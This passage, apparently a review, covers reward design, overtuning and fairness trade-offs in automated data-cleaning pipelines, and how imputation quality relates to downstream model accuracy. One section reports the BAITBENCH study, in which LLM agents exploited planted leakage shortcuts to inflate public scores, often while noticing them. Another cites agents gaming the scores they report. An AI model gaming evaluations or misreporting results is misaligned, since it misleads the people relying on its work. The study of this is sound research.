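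Overtuning can be expressed as a share of the improvement that the search could have kept. If a search lowers the test error from 0.20 to 0.16 and then moves to a setting with an error of 0.17, it has lost a quarter of its improvement. A value above 1 means that the final setting is worse than the starting point.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed search records from seven earlier studies. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which the test score improved by less than 0.001, since dividing by such small gains gives unstable results. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, while about 10% ended up worse than where they started. Overtuning ranged from almost none in one study to more than half of the runs in two others.

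The danger is greatest for small datasets, which TabPFN v2 was designed for. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 17 datasets in which gaps between validation and test scores were common at 1,000 rows or fewer. Six of L2C-TFM's ten datasets are that small. In the first version of the L2C-TFM paper, R7 (TabPFN v2 accuracy) beat no cleaning by 1.9 points. This advantage nearly disappeared when the revised paper separated the selection rows from the test rows. The small datasets may partly explain the drop, but the revision also used more random seeds.

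AI agents that do machine-learning research face the same problem over longer searches. The paper *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on competition tasks in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap partly to agents gaming the scores they report and partly to using the same validation set for both the search and the final choice. I would treat this gap as an upper limit on what a better selection method could recover, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test rows.

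Repeated use of a test set does not always do much damage, so the number of attempts alone is a poor guide to the harm. A study of Kaggle competitions, also cited by Schneider and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting even though competitors submitted many models against the same public test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why overfitting stays small when an AI research agent repeatedly queries one validation set.

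The main safeguard is nested splits, which keep the outer test rows out of the search. They give an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance but do not improve the search's choice. The estimate is also noisy when the outer test set has only 31 rows, and the test set stops being independent if the designer keeps revising the system after seeing the result.

Cross-validation, which averages scores over several splits, can make the choice of pipeline more reliable. Another option is to draw new splits during the search, so that no pipeline can benefit from the same lucky rows throughout. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of 118 datasets in which reshuffling the splits improved performance on new data, especially when the search otherwise relied on a single validation set. Reserving a further set of rows just for the final selection made performance worse. This is a familiar trade-off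 on a small table, where every row used for checking is unavailable for training.

### Harm that overall accuracy hides

A pipeline can improve accuracy on properly separated test rows and still make the model worse for some people. In the 100-row example, raising accuracy on the easy rows from 95% to 100% adds four correct predictions, while lowering accuracy on the hard rows from 50% to 40% removes two. Overall accuracy rises from 86% to 88%, so R2 (accuracy only) increases even if all the hard rows belong to one group of patients.

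Guha and colleagues tested this with 26,400 models on five datasets covering income, credit and heart disease. They compared models trained with and without automated repairs, using logistic regression, nearest neighbours and boosted decision trees. For missing values, they compared imputing the incomplete training rows with deleting them.

They measured fairness in two ways. Equal opportunity compares recall between a privileged and a disadvantaged group. In lending, recall is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. The table gives the percentage of configurations in which each measure became significantly better or worse, for groups defined by only one of sex, race or age.

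| Repair | Accuracy: better / worse | Equal opportunity: better / worse | Predictive parity: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 43.5 / 13.0 | 14.8 / 37.0 | 30.6 / 22.2 |
| Outliers | 22.2 / 47.6 | 3.7 / 48.7 | 14.8 / 23.8 |
| Label errors | 61.9 / 23.8 | 81.0 / 4.8 | 33.3 / 47.6 |

A performance-based reward would select the repairs that improved accuracy, so those cases matter most here. Imputing missing values improved accuracy in 47 configurations, and equal opportunity worsened in 21 of them. Repairing outliers improved accuracy in 42 configurations, and equal opportunity worsened in 28 of them and improved in none. These outlier repairs replaced values, whereas L2C-TFM deletes rows, so the rates may not apply to L2C-TFM.

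A fairness score based on the gap in recall can worsen even when both groups improve, if the privileged group improves more. Reporting recall for each group separately would show whether the disadvantaged group's recall fell.

*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier study by Fernando and colleagues, where imputation gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deleting incomplete rows. That study measured fairness only by demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction. According to the 2025 paper, incomplete rows may look fairer only because favourable outcomes are rarer in both groups.

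Cleaning can also harm one class more than another. In Berti-Equille's revised results, a fixed pipeline of mean imputation and standardisation lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and macro-F1 by about 7, compared with no cleaning. On imbalanced datasets with label noise, selecting pipelines by macro-F1 instead of accuracy raised test macro-F1 by 0.024 but slightly lowered accuracy.

The remedy is to check several metrics, including results for each class and group, and to reject a pipeline that worsens any of them beyond a stated limit. This is often feasible. Guha and colleagues examined 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness metric. In 37 of them, at least one repair did not worsen fairness, and in 17, a repair improved both fairness and accuracy.

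A designer who uses several fairness metrics still has to choose among them, because they can conflict. Repairing label errors usually improved equal opportunity, but it worsened predictive parity more often than it improved it. Results also depend on how the groups are defined. When Guha and colleagues combined two attributes, such as sex and race, imputing missing values improved predictive parity in 51.9% of configurations and worsened it in only 5.6%. A designer also can't check groups that the data don't record, and estimates for small groups are noisy.

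### Agents that write their own code

L2C-TFM's agent can only choose from a fixed list of operations, but agents built on large language models can write their own code, which gives them many more ways to raise a score. *BAITBENCH* tests how often these agents use an invalid method when a valid one is also available.

Prasad and colleagues created three kinds of prediction task, each with a training set, a public test set that the agent could score itself against, and a hidden test set. They planted a shortcut that raised the public score but did not work on the hidden rows. In the first kind, the training and public test rows shared sources, and in the second, they contained near-duplicates. In the third, the labels were random, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

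Each task came in sizes of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. Seven agents attempted ten versions of every task and size under two sets of instructions, for a planned 180 runs per agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two language models then judged whether each submitted solution was reward hacking, meaning that its score gain came from the shortcut or did not carry over to the hidden rows.

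On average, the two judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

The task made a larger difference than the choice of agent. The rate was 82.5% with shared sources, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with random labels. It also fell as the number of rows increased, from 70.7% at 100 rows to 52.7% at 10,000 and 47.9% at 100,000, although the shared-source task did not follow this trend. The high rate at 100 rows is a concern for data preparation, where many tables are small.

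Asking the agents to avoid shortcuts had little effect. Half of the runs included a rule that a higher score did not count if it came from leakage, duplicates or similar flaws. The rule lowered the shortcut rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, and four of the other agents showed no significant change. In a smaller follow-up, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

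These figures do not measure intent to cheat, because the judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation that ended in a solution with the expected gap between public and hidden scores. For example, a standard nearest-neighbour model could exploit near-duplicates without the agent noticing them. But in 59.3% of the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own writing, so ignorance cannot explain most of those cases.

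The judgments look fairly consistent. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from a different family gave an overall rate of 59.5%. Agreement with people was lower, at 19 of 25 clear cases, but Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult runs for that check.

For a data-preparation agent, hidden test rows are a better safeguard than instructions. In the two tasks with numerical targets, the median gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for runs classed as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, so the gap does not independently validate their labels, but it does show that the failure is easy to see on suitable new data. The hidden rows worked because the researchers knew which shortcut to remove from them. With real data, an ordinary random split can leave the same unknown shortcut in the training, public and hidden rows, and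 all three scores will then look good.

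## How do other data-preparation systems combine structural and performance rewards?

Scoring a pipeline on held-out rows usually requires training a model, which is slow when an agent tries thousands of pipelines. The score also comes only after the last cleaning step, so it doesn't show which step helped. If a four-step pipeline raises accuracy by two points, the gain could come from the imputer, the scaler or the combination. Some designers add rewards after each step that are faster to compute, many of them structural, as L2C-TFM does in its mixed rewards. Others try to make the performance reward itself faster to compute.

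### Rewards at every step and at the end

*AegisTS* cleans multivariate time series, such as hourly readings from several sensors on one machine. One agent picks the kind of fault to fix next (missing values, outliers or broken constraints) or ends the pipeline. A second agent picks the operation, and after each step it earns

r_low = μ₁ · smoothness − μ₂ · change + μ₃ · faults removed + μ₄ · light-model performance.

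Smoothness is higher when the series has fewer spikes. Change is the root-mean-square difference between the data before and after the step. Faults removed is the drop in the rate of the targeted fault, such as the share of missing values. The last term comes from a small model that trains quickly (DLinear for forecasting). When the researchers tuned the weights, they found that about 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 worked best.

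The agent that picks the kind of fault earns

r_high = λ₁ · r_low + λ₂ · overall fall in faults − λ₃ · computing cost − penalty,

with weights of about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. When the pipeline ends, this agent also earns

r_end = M(cleaned data) − M(dirty data),

where M is the performance of the target model, which for forecasting is an LSTM (a neural network for sequences).

r_end subtracts the dirty data's score, so the no-op earns zero and is the best choice under this term only when every other pipeline lowers the score. Under R6 (low distortion), by contrast, the no-op earns the maximum on every dataset. The impute-first rule in AegisTS also excludes the no-op on incomplete data, even when the downstream model would perform better if the gaps were left unfilled.

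The penalty is 5 when the agent repeats the same operation three times in a row without real improvement, and 0 otherwise. If the other terms lie between 0 and 1, the maximum reward for a step is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.82, so one penalty cancels the reward from about six perfect steps.

The need for such a harsh penalty may come from how AegisTS scores the light model. The text describes this term as a gain in performance, but the printed algorithm uses the model's score on the new data. Suppose the light model scores 0.9 both before and after a useless step. The gain is zero, but the score adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to r_low every time, so an agent can increase its reward by adding useless steps. An agent could also avoid the penalty, as the text describes it, by alternating between two useless operations.

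In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the reward and retrained the agents. Without the performance terms, the agent optimised only data quality, yet its repaired series were not consistently the closest to the clean originals. Without the fault rates, the repair error rose sharply and the downstream gains were limited. The researchers suggest that this second agent was making small distortions that suited the model, but they measured only error and performance, so other explanations are possible.

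A separate test varied the reward weights on two forecasting datasets. Raising the cost penalty increased the repair error and reduced the downstream gain, which the researchers attribute to the agent stopping too early. More weight on smoothness also made both results worse, because it held back necessary corrections. A heavier penalty on changes worsened both results on one dataset and had little effect on the other. These terms push the agent towards doing nothing, even though the reward still includes performance.

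### When a lower repair error doesn't improve forecasts

The AegisTS researchers injected errors into real series so they could compare each repair with the clean original. The table shows the results for IDF_OilTemp, a forecasting dataset with four sensor readings from heavy equipment at each of 1,024 time steps. Downstream gain is the change in a performance score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Repair error (lower is better) | Relative repair accuracy (higher is better) | Downstream gain |
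|---|---|---|---|
| Clean4TSDB | 0.0058 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| EDITOR | 0.0059 | 0.96 | 0.145 |
| AegisTS | 0.0082 | 0.99 | 0.167 |
| Randomly sampled pipelines | 0.0095 | 0.99 | 0.164 |
| DiffPrep, adapted to time series | 0.0113 | 0.99 | 0.156 |

Clean4TSDB, an existing cleaning tool, had the lowest repair error (normalised mean squared error against the true values) of the five methods, but it improved forecasting less than a tenth as much as randomly sampled pipelines did. Rewarding low repair error would therefore have favoured the worst of the five methods for forecasting, even with access to the true values.

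The researchers attribute this result to Clean4TSDB smoothing away trends that the forecaster needs. Low error was not harmful in itself, since EDITOR had almost the same error and gained 0.145. Relative repair accuracy, another comparison with the clean series, did reveal the problem. Clean4TSDB scored only 0.09 on it, while the other four methods scored at least 0.96.

Random pipelines also came within about 0.003 of AegisTS, so its elaborate reward contributed little on this dataset. The reward mattered more in classifying handwritten letters from motion data, where random pipelines lowered performance by 0.108 and AegisTS raised it by 0.066.

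In four of the six combinations of dataset and task in these experiments, the method with the lowest repair error also had the largest downstream gain. But that method was AegisTS each time, and its end reward uses the same target model as the final evaluation, an advantage Clean4TSDB and EDITOR don't have.

### Rewarding similarity to a known table

Fan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPrep*, trained a language-model agent for a broader job, which is to combine and reshape several source tables into one that fits a written description. They built the training tasks backwards from database queries, so the correct table was known. They then corrupted the source tables in ways that a cleaning operation could undo. The reward can therefore compare the agent's table with the answer, without a downstream model:

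R = α · R_out + β · R_part + γ · R_llm.

R_out is 1 if the table is exactly right and 0 otherwise. R_part gives partial credit when it is wrong, by averaging three scores:

- **Column names:** the number of names that the two tables share, divided by the number of different names in either.
- **Row count:** e^(−|n − n*| / n*), where n is the number of rows in the agent's table and n* the number in the correct one.
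- **Content:** the share of cells that match, counting only columns whose names match.

R_llm comes from a second language model, such as GPT-4o, that judges the agent's reasoning.

Partial credit lets an agent raise its reward without correcting the table's values. Suppose the agent's table has the right number of rows, but all the column names and values are wrong. It scores 0 for names, 1 for row count and 0 for content, so R_part is 1/3. Correcting the column names raises R_part to 2/3, even though all the values are still wrong.

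Fan and colleagues warn of this shortcut and added the judge to discourage it. The judge checks whether the pipeline carries out the agent's plan, whether later plans respond to error messages, and whether the agent had evidence that an approach was failing before abandoning it. None of these criteria concerns the values in the table. An agent that planned to rename the columns and then did so would meet the first criterion.

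The ablation shows the percentage of tasks in each of three test sets for which an agent built on the Qwen3-8B model produced exactly the right table.

| Reward | Synth-Spider | Synth-Bird | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 65.99 | 53.39 | 39.93 |
| Without the judge | 64.54 | 51.67 | 39.12 |
| Exact match only | 61.85 | 47.15 | 37.22 |

Removing the judge lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points. On Synth-Spider, the drop was about 29 of 2,008 tasks. Fan and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the judge prevents reward hacking such as renaming, but they don't report how many pipelines used renaming this way.

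The same table gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Adding partial credit to the exact-match reward raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.5 points, but accuracy should have fallen if the agent had relied mainly on renaming. The formula does let an agent exploit partial credit by renaming, but the trained agent probably didn't do this much.

The ablation is stronger evidence that an agent learns slowly from an all-or-nothing reward. After training on worked examples, and before reinforcement learning, the agent solved 60.7% of the Synth-Spider tasks. Reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward added 1.2 percentage points, and with all three parts of the reward it added 5.3. The exact-match agent produced a table slightly more often (98.7% of tasks against 97.5%), but the table was wrong in 37% of tasks, against 31% with the full reward. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid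 complex steps that might cause an error.

### A reward that checks only the column names

*MontePrep* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar task in which the system knows the required column names but never sees the correct table. A language model proposes the steps, and Monte Carlo tree search selects which partial pipelines to extend based on the scores of the finished pipelines they led to. The model is not trained on these scores.

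In one version, the language model rates its own pipeline as 0, 0.5 or 1. With early prompts, it often gave high ratings to programs that ran but did the wrong thing, so Ge and colleagues gave it a stricter scoring guide. Another version, which they call the execution-aware reward, runs the pipeline and computes

reward = required column names present in the output / required column names.

A hybrid reward combines the language model's judgment with the result of running the pipeline. On the 105 tasks of the Smart Building benchmark, the self-assigned reward led to 47 correct tables (44.8%), the hybrid to 62 (59.0%) and the execution-aware reward to 72 (68.6%). On a larger benchmark of 481 tasks, the three rewards led to correct tables in 83.8%, 87.9% and 88.6% of tasks, respectively.

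MontePrep's execution-aware reward does not depend on the values in the output. The system's operations include adding a column filled with a constant, so on any task a pipeline could earn the full reward by adding such a column for each required name that is missing. Extra columns do not lower the reward, because the formula divides only by the number of required names.

This reward probably works because the search is unlikely to exploit it. The language model proposes pipelines that are meant to solve the task, so a missing column is good evidence that a step failed. The search makes at most ten attempts and stops once two of them earn the full reward. An agent trained on the same score for thousands of episodes would have far more chances to discover the constant columns.

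Even this short search has problems. Switching from the self-assigned to the execution-aware reward on Smart Building raised the average share of matching column names by 30 points, but the share of correct tables by only 24. When Ge and colleagues collected more full-scoring pipelines before stopping, accuracy fell at first and later recovered. They attribute the fall to lower-quality pipelines entering the pool. A reward that checks only names can't filter these out.

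### Making performance rewards affordable

*ReClean* (Abdelaal, Yayak and colleagues) removes the delay between action and reward by making each episode a single step. An agent chooses an imputation method for each faulty row, a model trains on the repaired rows, and the reward compares the model's validation loss with the average of its last ten losses. Training takes 2,000 rounds, so the system runs every imputation method once in advance and looks up the repaired rows when needed, which cuts the running time from hours to minutes. Precomputing repairs is harder for ordered pipelines, because the result of an imputation depends on the steps before it and the system would have to store a table for every sequence.

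ReClean takes its validation rows from those that an error detector marked as clean. This keeps the validation rows fixed, but they are cleaner than the data the model is likely to be used on. On a smart-factory dataset, ReClean beat the best single imputation method by about 1% on the validation set. That set also guided training, so part of the small gain may be luck.

*CleanSurvival* (Koka, Selby and colleagues, 2025) applies Q-learning to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a relapse. It selects methods for imputation, outlier detection and feature extraction based on how well the user's chosen survival model performs. Koka and colleagues report that it finds a good pipeline up to ten times faster than random search.

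*LLaPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward mainly on the finished pipeline's performance and is designed to find good pipelines in fewer attempts. Its agent gets advice from a language model. This advice affects which pipelines the agent tries, but not how they are rewarded. Over 18 datasets, average accuracy was 0.791 without advice, 0.833 with advice at regular intervals and 0.820 with advice only when accuracy stopped rising.

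The version that waits for a stall called the language model 9 times over 50 episodes, compared with 25 times for regular advice. Chang and colleagues attribute the reduction to its monitoring of the accuracy trend. As printed, however, the rule requires five recorded accuracies before the first call and at least five episodes between calls. This allows at most nine calls in 50 episodes, so the minimum spacing could explain the whole reduction.

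An agent can miss better pipelines even when its reward accurately reflects downstream performance. On a housing dataset, both advised versions of LLaPipe settled on mean imputation alone, with an accuracy of 0.908. TPOT, an older system that evolves pipelines by mutation and selection, reached 0.941. LLaPipe settled on a near-trivial pipeline because the agent failed to find a better one, not because the reward favoured it.

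Ni, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPipe*, also reward only the finished pipeline, but they use the result to adjust every step at once. They train the agent to build each pipeline with a probability proportional to its reward R. For a valid pipeline with steps a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss is

(log Z + Σ log π(aₙ) − log R)²,

where π(aₙ) is the probability of choosing step aₙ and Z is a learned total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only two pipelines exist, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, Z should be 1.5 and the probabilities 60% and 40%. If the agent builds the better one only half the time, the loss raises the probability of its choices all the way back to the imputer. Failed pipelines count for less in the loss, because the search space contains so many of them.

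When probabilities are proportional to reward, pipelines of similar quality get nearly equal probabilities. If R is plain accuracy, two pipelines with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 get probabilities of 50.6% and 49.4%. FlowPipe therefore has to draw several pipelines and keep the best. To save time, it trains once, on 353 datasets, and then takes 10 to 52 seconds on average to produce a pipeline for a new dataset, depending on the benchmark.

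On one benchmark, FlowPipe's average accuracy was 0.896, against 0.806 for the best earlier system. The paper's list of symbols defines the reward by test performance, but the main text defines it by validation performance. If the system used test scores to choose among the pipelines it sampled, the reported accuracy would be too high.

Reusing a trained agent also risks a poor fit to the new data. *AegisTS* applied agents trained on one dataset to another with the same kind of task, and performance improved in five of six cases. In the sixth, agents trained on handwriting data lowered performance on a sign-language dataset by 0.003, whereas agents trained on the sign-language dataset had raised it by 0.133.

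### Frequent cheap signals against rare faithful ones

Scoring intermediate steps with a light model can save a lot of time. Suppose the light model takes 2 seconds to train and the target model takes 60. For a five-step pipeline, scoring every step with the light model and the finished pipeline with the target model takes 70 seconds, while using the target model at every step takes 300. Over 1,000 episodes, the totals are about 19 hours and 83 hours.

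Frequent rewards can outweigh the one that reflects downstream performance simply because there are more of them. In AegisTS, a single step can earn up to 0.82 under the assumptions above. The end reward for the best method on IDF_OilTemp would be only 0.15 higher than for the worst, and the printed formulas don't give the end reward any extra weight. A slightly better step reward could therefore cancel that whole difference. Once trained, AegisTS follows its learned preferences without testing the finished pipeline on the target model, so nothing corrects such a bias before the data are used.

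Rewarding each step for the improvement it makes, rather than for the current score, removes the incentive to add useless steps. If the light model's score goes from 0.70 to 0.78, then 0.75, then 0.80, the step rewards are 0.08, −0.03 and 0.05, which add up to the total improvement of 0.10. Further steps that don't change the score add zero. The pipeline that scores best with the light model may still differ from the one that scores best with the target model. A sensible compromise is to guide the search with rewards that are quick to compute, then choose among the best finished pipelines by the target model's performance on fixed validation rows.

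## How well do data-quality scores predict model performance?

A structural score can guide a search only if models trained on higher-scoring tables tend to predict better. Researchers have tested this without reinforcement learning, by comparing the quality of imputed values, cleaned tables and filtered text with the performance of models trained on them. Higher quality usually improves performance a little, but the benefit depends on the model and dataset, and in some cases higher-quality data leads to worse performance.

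### The most accurate imputation is an average

Most imputation studies evaluate a method by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the filled values and the true ones. This is a stricter test than completeness, because arbitrary guesses do badly on it. But it favours methods that fill each gap with the expected value given the observed data.

Suppose patients aged 40 have a pulse of 60 or 80, equally often, and patients aged 60 have a pulse of 70 or 90. One 60-year-old's pulse is missing. Filling in 80, the average for that age, is always wrong by 10, so the squared error is 100. Drawing 70 or 90 at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so the expected squared error is 200. In general, filling the gap with a value c gives an expected squared error of

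variance + (mean − c)²,

where the mean and variance are those of patients of the same age. The error is smallest when c equals that mean, known as the conditional mean, even though no 60-year-old in the example has a pulse of 80. A random draw has twice the minimum error.

Averages vary less than the values they replace. The four possible pulses have a variance of 125, but the two age averages, 70 and 80, have a variance of only 25. If half the pulses in a large table are missing at random and conditional means fill the gaps, the column's variance drops to 75. The correlation between age and pulse rises from 0.45 to 0.58, the same kind of inflation that regression imputation caused in the ozone data. Filling the gaps with random draws would leave the variance and correlation roughly unchanged.

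van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, compared the two methods on simulated tables of 1,000 rows in which half the values of one variable were missing. The table shows his averages over 200 simulations for a variable that the other columns predict only weakly, with gaps completely at random.

| Quantity | Complete data | Conditional mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
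| Share above the true 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with a predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The random draws have double the error of the conditional mean but reproduce every other quantity almost exactly. The conditional mean's bias is much smaller when the other columns predict the variable well, and the standard deviation then fell only from 1.15 to 1.11. Van Buuren found the same trade-off between error and accurate statistics in standard software. The missForest package, which predicts each missing value with a random forest, had the lower error, while the mice package, which draws values at random, stayed closer to the true statistics.

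An agent rewarded for low error would therefore fill in the conditional mean, while one rewarded for low distortion from the true data would fill in the draw. Low error and low distortion are both reasonable definitions of quality, but neither determines which choice would help a downstream model more.

### Large gains in imputation bring small gains in prediction

In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) measured how much a prediction model benefits from better imputation. They took 19 regression datasets and deleted each value with a probability of 20% or 50%. They filled the gaps using four imputers, ranging from the column mean to missForest, then made predictions with three models: a basic neural network, a neural network designed for tables (SAINT) and boosted decision trees (XGBoost).

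For each model, ten random splits of each dataset gave 40 pairs of imputation and prediction accuracy. Both are R² scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Le Morvan and Varoquaux fitted a line through the 40 points. Its slope is the gain in prediction accuracy per unit gain in imputation accuracy.

The slopes were mostly positive but rarely exceeded 0.1, and for XGBoost they averaged about 0.025 or less. With half the values missing, the best imputer beat the worst by about 0.3, so switching from the worst to the best would raise XGBoost's R² by only about 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075. Across datasets, the effect was statistically significant for the basic neural network but not for SAINT or XGBoost.

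These estimates are probably too high, because values missing completely at random are the easiest to fill in. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made high values more likely to be missing, the slopes were lower. For SAINT and XGBoost, better imputation was even associated with slightly worse predictions on average. Filling gaps with the column mean worked well here, probably because it marks which cells were missing.

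Theory already gave a reason to expect this. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that a sufficiently flexible model, given unlimited data, makes the best possible predictions after almost any imputation, regardless of why values are missing.

A more accurate imputed value can complicate the relationship a model has to learn. Suppose a disease affects exactly those patients whose pulse is above 85. Half of the 60-year-olds in the earlier example have it, so a 60-year-old with a missing pulse has a 50% risk. If the imputer writes 0, a value no living patient has, the model can learn that a pulse of 0 at age 60 means a 50% risk. Writing 80 is far more accurate, but in a larger table with pulses of every value, a 60-year-old with a measured pulse of 79 or 81 would have no risk. The model would then have to learn a sudden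 jump to 50% at exactly 80.

The proof has little bearing on small tables, where a model may not have enough examples to learn such a rule. A simpler solution is to add an indicator column that records which cells were missing. In Le Morvan and Varoquaux's experiments, indicators generally improved predictions and made the choice of imputer matter less. On a bike-sharing demand dataset, adding them reduced the basic neural network's slope from 0.23 to −0.01. Indicators helped even when values were missing completely at random, so that the gaps carried no information about the outcome. Shuffling each row's indicators, which kept the number of gaps but hid their location, removed the benefit.

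When gaps do carry information, accurate imputation can make predictions worse. *missForestPredict* (2024) reports experiments in which tree-based models predicted better with mean imputation than with the complete original data. The likely reason, again, is that the constant fill value let the models detect which values had been missing, though the paper does not prove this. If so, an imputer with zero error would have done worse than the column mean because it would have removed that information.

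In *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023) found that the best imputations did not always lead to the best classifications. According to Le Morvan and Varoquaux's summary, the choice of imputer had a statistically significant but small effect.

Imputation error still has some value as a guide. *When to Impute?* (2020) notes that more accurate imputation often improves downstream models, and the mostly positive slopes are consistent with this. The error is most informative when the outcome is a linear function of the inputs. If risk rises by the same amount with each extra heartbeat per minute, the average risk of 60-year-olds equals the risk at their average pulse, so the conditional mean is the right value to fill in. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux replaced the real outcomes with simulated linear ones, the slopes stayed similar,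 but the correlation between imputation and prediction accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 higher, meaning that better imputation more reliably accompanied better prediction.

### Data errors and TabPFN v2

In *Out in the Wild*, Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) ran more than 10,000 experiments on 67 datasets to study how data errors affect TabPFN v2. They added errors to 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows, in about a fifth of the columns, by deleting values, multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 (like the extra zero in patient F's pulse), or swapping one category for another.

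They measured how far errors moved TabPFN v2's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each row inside the model, and how well a simple linear classifier could predict the true class from those embeddings. This evidence is indirect because they did not measure the model's own predictions, and an embedding can move without changing the predicted class.

Missing values did the least damage in most settings, and swapped categories generally did the most. The linear classifier's average ROC-AUC over all rows stayed roughly between 0.91 and 0.94, so even the worst errors left most of the useful information in place. Unusually, a linear classifier could distinguish rows with multiplied numbers from the others almost perfectly, which suggests that TabPFN v2 has some built-in ability to detect outliers.

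This result counts against using completeness as a reward, because completeness measures missing values, the errors that TabPFN v2 tolerated best, and ignores swapped categories. That tolerance of missing values may also help explain why R7 (TabPFN v2 accuracy) had so little advantage over no cleaning in the revised L2C-TFM paper.

Cleaning may still be worthwhile. TabPFN v2 uses the labelled rows as context, so errors in those rows also moved the embeddings of rows without errors. Cleaning the context reduced this movement in most settings, but did little for test rows that were themselves corrupted. The study leaves newer models, such as TabICL, to future work.

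### How often does cleaning help?

*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) is the standard reference for conventional models. It cleaned 14 real datasets, trained seven kinds of classifier, and repeated every comparison on 20 random splits. Differences counted only if they were statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with each result.

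| Error type | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49 | 27 | 24 |
| Wrong labels | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Outliers | 31 | 61 | 8 |
| Inconsistent spellings | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 11 | 67 | 22 |

Li and colleagues did not train models on tables with missing values, so the comparison is between imputing those values and deleting the incomplete rows. R1 (completeness and retention) is always higher for imputation, but deletion gave significantly better predictions in 24% of the comparisons.

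A cleaner can improve a structural score by wrongly deleting rows as duplicates. The detectors sometimes flagged rows that were not duplicates, and deleting them removed useful examples. The more aggressive detector hurt performance in 34% of its comparisons, while a simple check of whether two rows shared the same key did so in 11%. A score that counted suspected duplicates would have been higher for the aggressive detector.

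The figures for wrong labels combine two different tests. In the first, Li and colleagues cleaned only the test data, and the score rose in 75% of comparisons even though the model stayed the same. Many of the label changes were probably correct, because the researchers had added most of the errors themselves. In the second, they cleaned the training data and compared the old and new models on the same cleaned test set. The new model was better in 19% of comparisons and worse in 22%.

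More elaborate repairs were not reliably better. HoloClean, a system that infers the most probable value for each cell from the rest of the table, beat deletion in 38% of comparisons and lost in 33%. Filling gaps with the median or the most common category beat deletion in 64% and lost in 5%. The results also varied between datasets. Imputation helped in 86% of comparisons on US census data, but made no significant difference in 88% of those on Airbnb listings.

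Choosing the classifier and cleaning method by validation score made cleaning less harmful. Cleaning outliers then hurt performance in none of eight comparisons, though it helped in only one. Cleaning duplicates still hurt performance in three of eight.

CleanML used a fixed procedure for steps such as scaling, so cleaning may have made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the pipeline. When researchers later ran its binary classification datasets through auto-sklearn and AutoGluon, which search for a whole pipeline, including the model, most of the benefit of cleaning disappeared. Imputing missing values beforehand raised balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) by at most one percentage point, and cleaning outliers gave no improvement. Removing duplicates from a film dataset lowered balanced accuracy by five points.

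The search found models that were less affected by the errors. For example, a fifth of the ages are missing from the Titanic passenger data, and the models relied less on age and more on other columns, such as the fare. A completeness score counts every missing value equally, whether the column is important to the model or barely used.

The same researchers then gave auto-sklearn four outlier detectors and two more advanced imputers to test whether an optimiser would choose to clean data. It used outlier detection on most of the datasets, including some without known outliers, but its accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. They attribute the decline to the larger search overfitting the validation rows. An optimiser's decision to clean data is therefore weak evidence that the data needed cleaning.

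Most of these datasets had few errors, which limits how much cleaning could achieve. A dataset on flight delays was much worse, with 17% of its labels wrong and 22% to 37% of the values missing in three columns. Using a clean version raised balanced accuracy by five points. The accuracy of the repairs also matters. In the two CleanML datasets where people filled in missing values or corrected labels, their repairs led to better models than the best automatic method.

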